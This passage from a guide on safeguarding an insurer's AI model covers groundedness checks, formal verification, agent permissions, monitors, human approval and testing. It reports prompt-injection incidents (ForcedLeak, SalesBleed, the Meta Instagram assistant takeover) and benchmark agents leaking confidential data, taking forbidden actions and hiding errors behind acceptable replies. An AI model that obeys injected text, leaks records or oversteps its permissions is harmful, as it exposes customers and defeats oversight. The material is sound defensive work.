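Suppose the reply tells Anna that her policy covers burst pipes, that the limit is $5,000, that she pays the first $250, and that an adjuster visited on Tuesday. If her file supports everything except the visit, Ragas, an open-source tool, would report 0.75, the share of supported claims. Other tools reject the whole reply if any sentence fails. That suits an insurer better, because three correct statements don't make up for a wrong limit. However, false alarms add up across claims, as they do across filters. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of supported claims could reject about 19% of correct four-claim replies.

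Splitting can also remove context. A detector that reads "It also applies to the hallway" by itself cannot tell what "it" means.

### Amazon's scores and Microsoft's verdicts

Amazon's contextual grounding checks give each reply two scores. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the reply, and the relevance score measures whether the reply answers the question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. The customer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and the product can block replies that fall below either minimum.

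The default Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. A reply that begins "I'm sorry about your kitchen" could score lower because of that phrase. The Standard tier allows for such phrases, and AWS suggests starting with it and a threshold of 0.7. If a developer later updates the guardrail and leaves out the tier setting, the guardrail silently returns to Classic, and the same reply may score differently.

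Text that a developer labels as a grounding source skips the guardrail's other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, unless the developer adds a second label. If the insurer labelled Anna's repair quotation only as a source, the prompt-attack filter would not check it for hidden instructions.

Microsoft's detector labels answers as grounded or ungrounded instead of giving a score. A slower mode explains which parts lack support, and Microsoft recommends it for debugging. The detector officially supports only English, so an insurer whose policyholders write in German would need to test it on German replies first.

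### What benchmarks have found

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 6,500 examples, about half of them unsupported. The researchers work for Quotient AI, whose detector ranked first. The false positive rates below are estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The last two columns give accuracy on two parts of the benchmark, where guessing would score about 50%.

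| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Swapped numbers, dates and names | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 93% | 29% | 81% | 60% |
| Bespoke MiniCheck 7B | 94% | 33% | 77% | 51% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 92% | 30% | 88% | 94% |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 95% | 38% | 74% | 70% |
| Microsoft Azure Groundedness | 80% | 23% | 71% | 50% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 84% | 34% | 48% | 92% |
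| Google Vertex AI Grounding | 92% | 46% | 59% | 88% |

The examples with swapped details matter most to an insurer. In these, the researchers replaced the right answer with another of the same type from the same text. A model might make a similar mistake by confusing the limit with the amount Anna pays herself. Microsoft's and Google's products often missed the swap or flagged a correct answer.

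On long summaries, Quotient's and Bespoke's detectors, which check one sentence at a time, flagged nearly everything. Emery and colleagues attribute this to lost context. The false positive rates may be higher than the insurer would see, because the researchers added ten irrelevant passages to each supported example but none to the unsupported ones. The products may also have improved since.

Testing a detector on artificial errors can greatly overstate its performance. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model separately on several datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset where a model had been asked to write wrong answers, but only 0.66 on TRIVIA+, their new set of 3,224 answers with naturally occurring errors. No detector reached 0.70 on TRIVIA+. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet simply prompted to act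 as a judge, caught 82% of unsupported answers, but its precision of 60% implies that it also flagged about 29% of the supported ones. Newer models would probably do better.

Chen and colleagues had annotators mark each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An invented visit by an adjuster would be "not mentioned", and a limit of $50,000 would be "contradicted". The task was hard for people too, and individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. Detection was worse on long documents. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on texts over 5,000, and a policy booklet is much longer than that. The insurer can reduce this problem by giving the detector only the relevant sections.

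Better retrieval alone won't remove these errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten models the same evidence, and their accuracy still ranged from 72% to 85% on one set of claims and from 48% to 72% on a harder one. All ten left some claims undecided that the reference labels marked as supported or refuted, though some of the evidence may have been incomplete.

A bigger model isn't necessarily much better at detecting unsupported claims. In *HalluGuard* (2025), a detector with 4 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 75.7%, against 75.9% for the much larger GPT-4o. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, likewise found that small models matched GPT-4o while running orders of magnitude faster.

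### Translating a policy rule into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks replace the judgement of support with a logical proof, at least in part. Suppose the insurer pays for floor damage from a burst pipe unless the home has been empty for more than 60 days in a row. A language model first translates this sentence into variables and rules:

```
(=> (and pipeBurst (<= daysEmpty 60)) floorCovered)
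(=> (> daysEmpty 60) (not floorCovered))
```

The arrow means "if … then". The first rule grants cover if a pipe burst and the home was empty for at most 60 days, and the second refuses cover after a longer absence.

Anna writes that a pipe burst while she was away for three weeks, and the assistant replies that the floor is covered. Several language models separately translate her message into the premises pipeBurst = true and daysEmpty = 21, and the reply into the claim floorCovered = true. A program called an SMT solver then looks for any case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. The first rule excludes every such case, so the verdict is "valid".

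The table shows what happens to the same reply, "Yes, the floor is covered", when a policyholder describes the absence differently.

| What the policyholder writes about a burst pipe | Days empty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| We were away for three weeks | 21 | Valid |
| We were away for three months | 90 | Invalid, because it breaks the second rule |
| Nothing about an absence | Unknown | Satisfiable, meaning true in some cases and false in others |
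| The house stood empty all summer, and I slept there every night | 90 and 0 | Impossible, because the premises conflict |
| We've been away on and off since spring | Translations disagree | Translation ambiguous |

For a "satisfiable" verdict, the product returns one case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Here the cases might be absences of 10 and 90 days, so the assistant needs to ask how long the home was empty. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the product only reports its findings, so the insurer's developers must write the code that blocks or rewrites the reply. The product also supports only US English and cannot check a reply while the model is still writing it.

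The solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a park that charges $50 for entry but offers a low-season price, a senior discount and discounted credits. A chatbot told a senior that $35.40 was not enough to get in, and two older Claude models accepted that answer. The solver found that the visitor could buy 15 credits for $9 and enter for about $35.34 in total.

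### Where the translation goes wrong

The proof shows only that the answer follows from the logic, which language models write. If they translate "three months" as 3 instead of 90, the solver will give the insurer a valid proof of the wrong answer, that the floor is covered. *CPUNeSy* (2026) warns that such an answer is just as convincing as one from a model's invented reasoning.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls variable descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. The description "How long the home was empty" is too vague. A better one would specify consecutive days, explain how to convert weeks and months, and state whether a neighbour's visits count as occupation. By default, the models' translations must all agree, but the models can all make the same misreading.

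Exceptions can cause errors when a policy is translated into formal logic. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section makes exceptions, including for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation kept the general rule and the exception as separate rules that contradicted each other, so a correct answer about denied boarding was judged "impossible". The insurer's booklet probably has similar exceptions, perhaps for a policyholder in hospital. AWS limits source documents to 50,000 characters, so the insurer may also have to split the booklet, which could separate a rule from its exception.

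Some facts have no variable. If Anna said she had loosened the pipe herself, the two rules above would still give "valid", because neither deals with deliberate damage. The product would probably list her remark as untranslated, and the insurer should hold back any reply with an untranslated remark that could affect cover.

Companies can find these errors before launch in several ways. AWS produces a report that links each rule to the sentences behind it, so a claims expert can check the rules without reading logic. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose translating the logic into English and back, then testing whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS announced a tool that changes a policy until it passes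 the customer's tests. The tool can miss errors that those tests don't cover, so an insurer that forgot to test hospital stays could still deploy a policy without that exception.

### What "99%" means

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives no method for the figure in its title. The closest published measure is the 99.4% "soundness" that An and colleagues, who mostly work at AWS, later reported. Soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

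soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%

An and colleagues compared Amazon's checker with other methods on questions about 59 documents. One of the measures doesn't penalize rejecting correct answers, so a checker that rejected every answer would score 100% on it. Only 42.4% of the verdicts from Amazon's checker were right, because it approved so few correct answers.

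| Method | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge | 6.3% | 35.4% |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that false approvals do far more harm than false rejections in regulated industries. That is reasonable, but a buyer who reads "99% accuracy" is unlikely to expect the product to withhold approval from 85% of correct answers. The researchers also created most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition, and real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch.

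Nobody had reviewed the rules in that test. After several hours of expert review of the rules for Ryanair's policy, the checker approved 45.5% of right answers, up from 25%, and none of the 18 wrong ones. Because the test had so few wrong answers, the true rate at which the checker approves them could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while improving the rules.

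Letting a model revise rejected answers helps too. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%, according to Amazon's own checker. Many of the improved answers had originally left out a condition. Anna's revised reply might be "Yes, provided your home wasn't empty for more than 60 days", which is also more useful. Revision makes replies slower, since each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

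### Answering, abstaining or passing the case on

The insurer should send a reply only when *p* × *W* is less than *H*, where *p* is the probability that the reply is wrong, *W* is the cost of a wrong reply and *H* is the cost of passing the case to a person. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) traces this "reject option" to work by Chow in 1970. If a handler costs $5 per case and a wrong reply costs $50, the insurer can accept a 10% chance of error, but only 2% if a wrong reply costs $250. Staff would have to label a sample of replies to find out how often replies with each grounding score are wrong, because a score of 0.7 is not a 70% probability.

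The next table uses invented costs for 10,000 coverage questions a month, of which the assistant gets 1,000 wrong. The detector has the recall and false positive rate that Microsoft's product had in HalluMix, and the logical check has the rates from An and colleagues' test with unreviewed rules. The table also makes the optimistic assumption that staff make no mistakes.

| Approach | Cases passed to staff | Wrong replies sent | Total if each costs $50 | Total if each costs $250 |
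|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every reply | 0 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Groundedness detector | 2,870 | 200 | $24,350 | $64,350 |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 8,641 | 18 | $44,105 | $47,705 |
| Staff answer everything | 10,000 | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The detector is the better choice when mistakes are cheap. When each mistake costs $250, perhaps because the insurer is liable for what its assistant promised, the logical check costs less than the detector but saves little compared with having staff answer everything. Reviewing the rules increases the savings. If the check approved 45.5% of right answers, as it did for Ryanair, the total cost would fall to about $34,000.

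If six in ten policyholders phone after the assistant abstains, for example by replying "I can't find that in your policy", each abstention costs the insurer $3 on average, and the other four go without an answer. When only one fact is missing, the assistant should ask for it. When a cheap detector gives an uncertain result, the insurer could also have a stronger model check the assistant's claim before involving staff, as *Jev-as-a-Judge* proposes. This works best when the two models make different mistakes.

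The table assumes that every wrong reply is unsupported by the company's files. Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 wrong replies accurately repeat outdated files. The detector would flag those only by accident, at its false positive rate of 23%, so 231 would reach policyholders. At $250 each, they would cost the insurer about $58,000 a month. Replacing the detector with a perfect one would save only about $34,000 a month on the other 700, so the insurer should update its files before it pays for a better detector.

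## Limiting what agents may do and when a person must approve

The insurer's filters and support checks examine text. That is enough while the assistant only answers questions, but once it can change records, the text may not reveal the harm. Anna Weber or a thief who has got into her email could write "Please pay my claim into my new account", and the reply "I've updated your account" would be polite and true in both cases.

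An agent's own mistakes can be just as hard to see in its replies. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that put a $15.50 checkout through twice. Its reply was acceptable and it took the expected actions in the expected order, so the error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across the 16 systems tested, 650 runs produced an acceptable reply but failed the task. Testing before launch cannot find every such error, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that someone has to supervise agents while they run.

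### How agents behave when only the prompt restrains them

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2025), from Salesforce AI Research, tested agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The agents attempted 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation, such as routing a service case or spotting an invalid product configuration in a quote. They worked in a Salesforce test system filled with about 84,000 synthetic records from two fictional companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. Their two tools could only search records, so the benchmark did not test whether the agents could change records safely.

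Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. At the consumer company, its score fell from 58% when the request came in a single message to 30% when a simulated user revealed the details over several turns. At the business company, it fell from 54% to 35%. The headline scores of about 58% and 35% therefore come from different companies. The researchers looked at 20 of the model's failed tasks and found that in nine the agent had not obtained all the information it needed.

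The researchers also asked the agents for other customers' personal details, internal figures and confidential company knowledge, all of which the agents should refuse to reveal. With the standard prompt, no model refused more than 3% of these requests at the business company. The researchers then added instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. The table gives results for single-message requests. Task completion covers two kinds of customer-facing task, which were harder than average.

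| Model | Refused, standard prompt | Refused, confidentiality prompt | Tasks completed, standard prompt | Tasks completed, confidentiality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

The instructions helped a lot, but the most capable agent still refused only a quarter of the requests, and it completed fewer legitimate tasks. Over several turns, it refused slightly fewer, 21.3%. A failure to refuse wasn't necessarily a leak, since the agent may have looked for the data and not found it. Even so, an insurer couldn't have relied on a prompt instruction to keep one policyholder's details from another.

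Huang and colleagues' work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but the models it tested are now old. Banerjee and colleagues, who also work at Salesforce, released results for 16 mostly newer systems in December 2026. Their 555 tasks require agents to change records, and a run succeeds only if it passes every check on the reply, the actions and the final state of the records. The systems' success rates ranged from 64% to 84%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5 second. The average in customer support, the area closest to the insurer's, was 56%. The tasks differ too much from CRMArena-Pro's to measure progress by comparing scores, and the December study left out the strongest models on sale that month.

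For a trust layer, the most useful results come from the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, such as a record the agent must not touch. Agents avoided every forbidden effect in 91.2% of runs, but did so and also finished the job in only 66.8%. In roughly one run in eleven, an agent did something forbidden or attempted it, because the benchmark also counts attempts that the tool rejected. This is far better than the indiscriminate disclosure seen in 2025, but a bank could not accept one forbidden action in every eleven sensitive cases.

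Results also varied between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds but succeeded in all three on only 78.2% of the tasks. A successful vendor demonstration is weak evidence that the agent will succeed at the same task again.

### A separate identity and a short list of tools

The agent needs its own identity to retrieve records, and that identity is just as useful when the agent changes them. The insurer can see which changes the agent made and can revoke the agent's access in seconds without locking out a claims handler.

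Permission to read a record should not include permission to change it. To handle a new payout account, the agent needs to read Anna's claim and submit a change request. It doesn't need to edit the account field directly, release payments or search other policies. The insurer can enforce this by giving the agent a narrow "request account change" tool instead of a general database tool.

How much a tool can access largely determines how much damage a successful attack can do. Poireault reports that in the SalesBleed demonstration, the researchers requested only company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could typically reach accounts, contacts and more. An agent that sorts incoming enquiries has little need for such a tool. Narrow permissions matter even more where masking is off, as it is for Salesforce's agents, because the model can read whatever the tool returns.

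With a small tool list, each new task needs another tool that someone has to build and maintain, so it is always tempting to add one broad tool that does everything. The insurer should treat a request for a broader tool as a request for new permissions and have the owner of the affected data approve it.

### Checking each tool call

A narrow tool can still receive the wrong details. The agent might mistype Anna's policy number, or text in a document might lead it to use someone else's. Before the tool runs, a check outside the model should compare the details of each proposed call with facts the model cannot alter. For the account change, the most important rule is that the policy number in the call must match the one attached to Anna's login. If the tool takes that number directly from the login, the model cannot supply a wrong one.

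Checks on single tool calls miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose Anna lets the insurer send a plumber a description of the damage and nothing else. The agent exports her whole claim, including her account number, to a file and then tries to send the file to the plumber. The tool is permitted, the plumber is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break Anna's instruction.

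Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor for such cases. It records what the agent's tools actually do, ignores the agent's own account, and tracks which data went into each file. If the agent makes a file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the history *L* of the new file includes the histories of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

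The plumber's file therefore inherits the label "contains account details" from the claim record, whatever the agent names the file. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares the file's recorded history with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when that history has gaps, and the version the researchers tested blocked these actions as well as violations.

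The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. These are good results, but the researchers wrote the test scenarios themselves. The monitor can also follow only tools that report their actions, so it can't trace the claim if an employee copies it into a chat window by hand.

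### Lists of permitted destinations

An insurer can make its agent much less useful to a data thief by listing the web addresses, email domains and services the agent may contact, and blocking the rest. The list works only while every address on it still belongs to the organisation the insurer meant to trust.

In July 2025 Noma Security, a company that tests AI systems, reported a flaw in Agentforce that it named ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News, text from an outsider could lead the agent to send customer records to a Salesforce-related domain that had expired but was still on the list of trusted destinations. Anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5. The list was meant to contain the damage when the model failed to separate outside text from instructions, but it didn't in this case because it still included the expired domain.

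Salesforce contained the problem by securing the domain again and allowing only trusted URLs in its agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* gives 8 September 2025 as the start of enforcement. Neither measure made the model better at ignoring instructions in outside text. Salesforce called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine for *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

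A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs found SalesBleed, a way around the new control that let data leave by a route the address check did not stop. They told Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records flaws of this kind in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the two companies patched them.

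The insurer should therefore apply its list to the agent's network connections and to the links in its replies, give each entry an owner, and remove entries when a contract or domain expires. It should also keep the entries narrow. Salesforce now removes unlisted addresses by default in Agentforce Coworker, which is still in beta. *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs as its example of an address to add. Adding it may be necessary for the product to work, but anyone can put a document on Google Docs, so trusting the whole domain includes trusting documents written by strangers.

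A destination list also does not stop harmful actions inside the company's own systems. If a thief persuades the agent to change Anna's payout account, the agent contacts only the insurer's database, and the money leaves later through the normal payment run. PromptArmor notes that address controls cover one channel and that an agent's tool calls need other defences, such as human approval.

### Fixed steps for regulated tasks

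For a task like this, the insurer should write the order of the steps into an ordinary program. The model can talk to Anna and collect the new number, but it cannot skip a step or decide that one is unnecessary. The program might work like this:

1. It asks Anna for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone number that has been on file for at least 30 days.
2. It checks the format of the new account number and asks the bank whether the account is in Anna's name.
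3. It saves the change as pending and notifies Anna at her existing phone number and email address.
4. It looks for warning signs, such as a recent change of phone number, and sends the case to a claims handler if it finds any.
5. It activates the new account after three working days if nobody has objected.

An incident at Meta shows what can happen without the identity check. Attackers used the company's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April 2026 and went undiscovered until 31 May.

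Reports of the cause differ slightly. According to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, attackers reportedly just asked the assistant to replace the victim's registered email address with their own. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* describes a faulty recovery tool that sent password reset links to unverified addresses. The second report is more specific, and it fits Meta's promise to fix the authentication check before relaunching the tool. The insurer can conclude from either report that the tool should have refused any address not already registered to the account, however reasonable the request seemed.

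Fixed steps can block legitimate policyholders. Someone who has lost her phone cannot receive the code, and someone whose bank spells her name differently may fail the second step. The insurer needs staff to help these people, and the staff need separate identity checks, because thieves will soon learn to claim that they have lost their phones.

### Limits on amounts and numbers of changes

Limits reduce the damage when other controls fail. The insurer could allow one account change per policy every 30 days and hold any payout above $5,000 if the receiving account is less than a week old. The payout rule needs to count related payments together, or an agent could split a large payout into small ones, just as the purchasing agent could split an order to stay under its approval threshold.

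It also helps to cap the total number of changes the agent can make in a day. Suppose policyholders normally request 500 account changes a month, or about 25 each working day. If the agent pauses after 60 changes in a day, an attack on many accounts soon stops and someone investigates. With an average payout of $4,000, attackers could redirect at most $240,000 in a day, and the three-day wait gives the insurer time to cancel the changes before it pays.

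The Meta attackers reached about 450 people a day on average. That would trigger the insurer's limit before noon, but on a service as large as Instagram it may have looked like normal traffic. Volume limits are therefore more useful to a company whose activity is modest and predictable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a more general version of these limits, in which the software that coordinates several agents calls in a person when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost.

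### How often reviewers approve the wrong thing

Many companies have a person click "approve" before an agent takes a risky action. Hossain and colleagues tested how well this works by having 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
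|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the ordinary screen, reviewers approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Giving them more information greatly reduced these errors. The benefit of arranging that information better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two rows was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two screens.

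Other experiments also found that people miss errors that have no obvious sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when the tests passed despite a fault, they often missed it and remained highly confident. A fraudulent account change usually has no obvious sign either, since the form is complete, the account exists and the screen shows no error.

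Faster review isn't necessarily more accurate. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors sooner and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An insurer that judges a new review screen by its reviewers' speed and self-reported confidence could therefore consider it a success even if it catches no additional fraud.

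All these experiments used artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in most empirical research on the subject. Experienced claims handlers know what fraud looks like and might do better than the unpaid volunteers. But the volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, half the requests were bad, and they knew their only task was to approve or refuse them. A handler who sees one bad request a week, at the end of a long afternoon, has much less reason to stay alert.

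### How volume turns approval into routine consent

If 2% of the insurer's 100,000 monthly messages need a person's approval and each takes three minutes, review takes 100 hours a month, or about five hours a working day. If each case needs approval at three points, review takes 300 hours a month. If one handler spends two hours a day on the original 2,000 requests, each request gets 72 seconds.

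Suppose 10 of the 2,000 requests are fraudulent. A handler who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time. Refusing a real policyholder brings a complaint the same afternoon, while approving a fraudulent request may cause no trouble for weeks, and by then nobody may remember who approved it. The handler gradually learns to approve by default. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described the same process with an AI tool: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

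Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users had chosen because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a person asked to approve a one-line command that runs a script cannot see what the script contains. Some reports involved both problems.

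Better screens alone won't solve this. If the insurer's handlers performed like the volunteers with the best screen, they would approve 2 or 3 of the 10 fraudulent requests and refuse about 280 of the 1,990 legitimate ones. Fewer than 3% of their refusals would be correct. After the first week of complaints, real handlers would probably refuse far fewer requests and so miss more of the fraud.

### Asking for fewer approvals

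The better solution is to ask much less often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents, recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also recommends that teams agree on these rules together, because the developers differed widely in how much freedom they gave their agents. The insurer might divide its agent's actions like this:

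| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read Anna's own policy and claim | Proceed |
| Correct a spelling mistake in her address | Proceed, and notify her |
| Change the payout account, with no warning signs | Proceed through the fixed steps |
| Change the payout account soon after a new phone number | A claims handler must approve |
| Change the payout account and pay into it the same day | Never |

If 40 of the 500 monthly account changes show a warning sign, a handler can spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than seven hours. Ten minutes is enough time to phone Anna on her old number, which is a better check than studying the form. If a quarter of the 40 cases turn out to be fraudulent, the handler has good reason to keep checking.

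The drawback is that no person sees the other 460 changes, so a thief who avoids every warning sign gets past the handlers. The insurer has to accept that risk knowingly, but can reduce it by sending a few random ordinary cases for review and by revising the warning signs whenever it discovers a fraud they missed.

The approval screen should show both the action and its consequence. For example, it could display "Approving this sends $4,800 on Thursday to an account added today. The phone number on this policy changed yesterday" instead of "Change payout account for policy 20817?", which is nearly useless. The program should assemble this text from the insurer's records, because an agent manipulated by a thief could write a reassuring summary. It should also tie the approval to the exact account number on the screen, so that the agent cannot get approval for one account and then submit another.

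Approval also works less well when people think they are already supervising the agent in another way. Developers who watched their agents' output and interrupted when necessary reviewed approval requests less closely, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The insurer should not assume that a supervisor watching a live feed of the agent's work will read each approval request carefully.

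### Undoing a change

The study of developers also recommends checkpoints that let people undo an agent's actions, so they do not have to catch every problem beforehand. The insurer would need to keep Anna's old account number and be able to restore it with one command. It should also be able to reverse a whole batch of changes, because a faulty agent may make the same mistake on 200 policies before anyone notices.

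Restoring the number does not bring back money already paid out. The three-day wait keeps the change reversible until Anna has had a chance to see the notice. It also delays payment to honest policyholders who need to replace a ruined floor, so the insurer could offer to pay into the old account immediately and apply the wait only to the new one.

After Meta discovered its breach, it disabled the assistant, invalidated the reset links and made affected users reset their passwords. TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit* adds that Meta promised to review similar account recovery processes across its platforms. These steps could return accounts to their owners. But Meta warned users that the intruders may also have seen their contact details and dates of birth, and these steps can't undo that exposure. The insurer can likewise restore Anna's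 account number after a bad change, but it can't take back her medical report once its agent has sent it, so it has to stop the agent beforehand.

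## Testing the layer and recording what it does

The insurer now has a permission check, data masking, content filters, a support check and fixed steps for payout changes. Its product team has to test each control before launch and notice if one stops working afterward, which can happen even if the insurer changes nothing.

### Writing pass conditions and test cases

A team should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls such conditions "production contracts". In its example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its structured output correctly and produce no security violations. Each kind of risk has its own limit because an average can hide a serious failure. If the insurer's assistant gets better at 40 coverage questions but starts leaking one account number, its average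 score still goes up.

The table gives possible conditions for the insurer, with three kinds of test case for each.

| Control | Pass condition | Ordinary case | Borderline case | Hostile case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The search returns only records the logged-in person may read | Anna Weber asks about her own claim | Anna asks about a policy she shares with her husband | Anna enters a stranger's claim number |
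| Data masking | No account number, whole or partial, reaches the model provider | A number in the usual format | The last four digits in an adjuster's note | A number written out in words |
| Content filter | The filter blocks requests for help with fraud and passes questions about it | How do I report a burglary? | What counts as exaggerating a claim? | A request to fake a burglary, presented as a scene for a novel |
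| Support check | The layer holds back any amount that the policy doesn't contain | A limit the model copied correctly | A limit that depends on a condition | A message insisting that the limit is $50,000 |
| Payout change | No new account becomes active without a second proof of identity | Anna enters the code from her phone | Anna has just changed her number | A thief writes that a handler has already approved the change |

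The ordinary cases show whether the layer blocks too much. Claims staff should agree on the right answers for the borderline cases before testing begins. If they can't agree, the condition is still too vague to test.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, suggests ways to build these tests, based partly on experience with an assistant in a clinical research platform. For factual questions, experts list the facts that an answer must contain, so the test doesn't depend on exact wording. For privacy, the team plants invented names and record numbers in the data and searches for them wherever they should not appear. Testers also try to break the system in any way they choose, and they keep each successful attack as a permanent test.

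Messages alone are enough to check only a few of the rules in a standard like Microsoft's, so some conditions need evidence from settings or logs.

### Testing controls singly and together

If a tester asks for help faking a burglary and the assistant refuses, the filter may have blocked the request, or the filter may have been off and the model itself refused. Nobody would notice that the filter was off until the vendor switched to a model that refuses less often. Zhou therefore recommends running the same prompts against the filter alone and then against the whole system.

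Whole-system tests find faults in how controls interact. For example, the support check may reject a correct answer because the reply refers to PERSON_0 while the file refers to Anna Weber, even though masking and the support check each passed their own tests. The team should also break parts of the layer on purpose, such as by making the checking model time out, to confirm that the request stops as intended.

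### How many times to run each test

Since results vary between runs, a single pass may be luck. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. Some prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. They leave open how many runs are enough, but a simple formula gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in *k* runs, if a prompt fails with probability *q* each time:

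chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Runs | Prompt that fails 1 time in 5 | Prompt that fails 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 14 | 96% | 51% |
| 60 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If a test fails one time in five, five runs would miss the failure about a third of the time. The insurer could run most tests three times and use 60 runs each only for a few dozen cases where a mistake would be serious, such as the payout changes.

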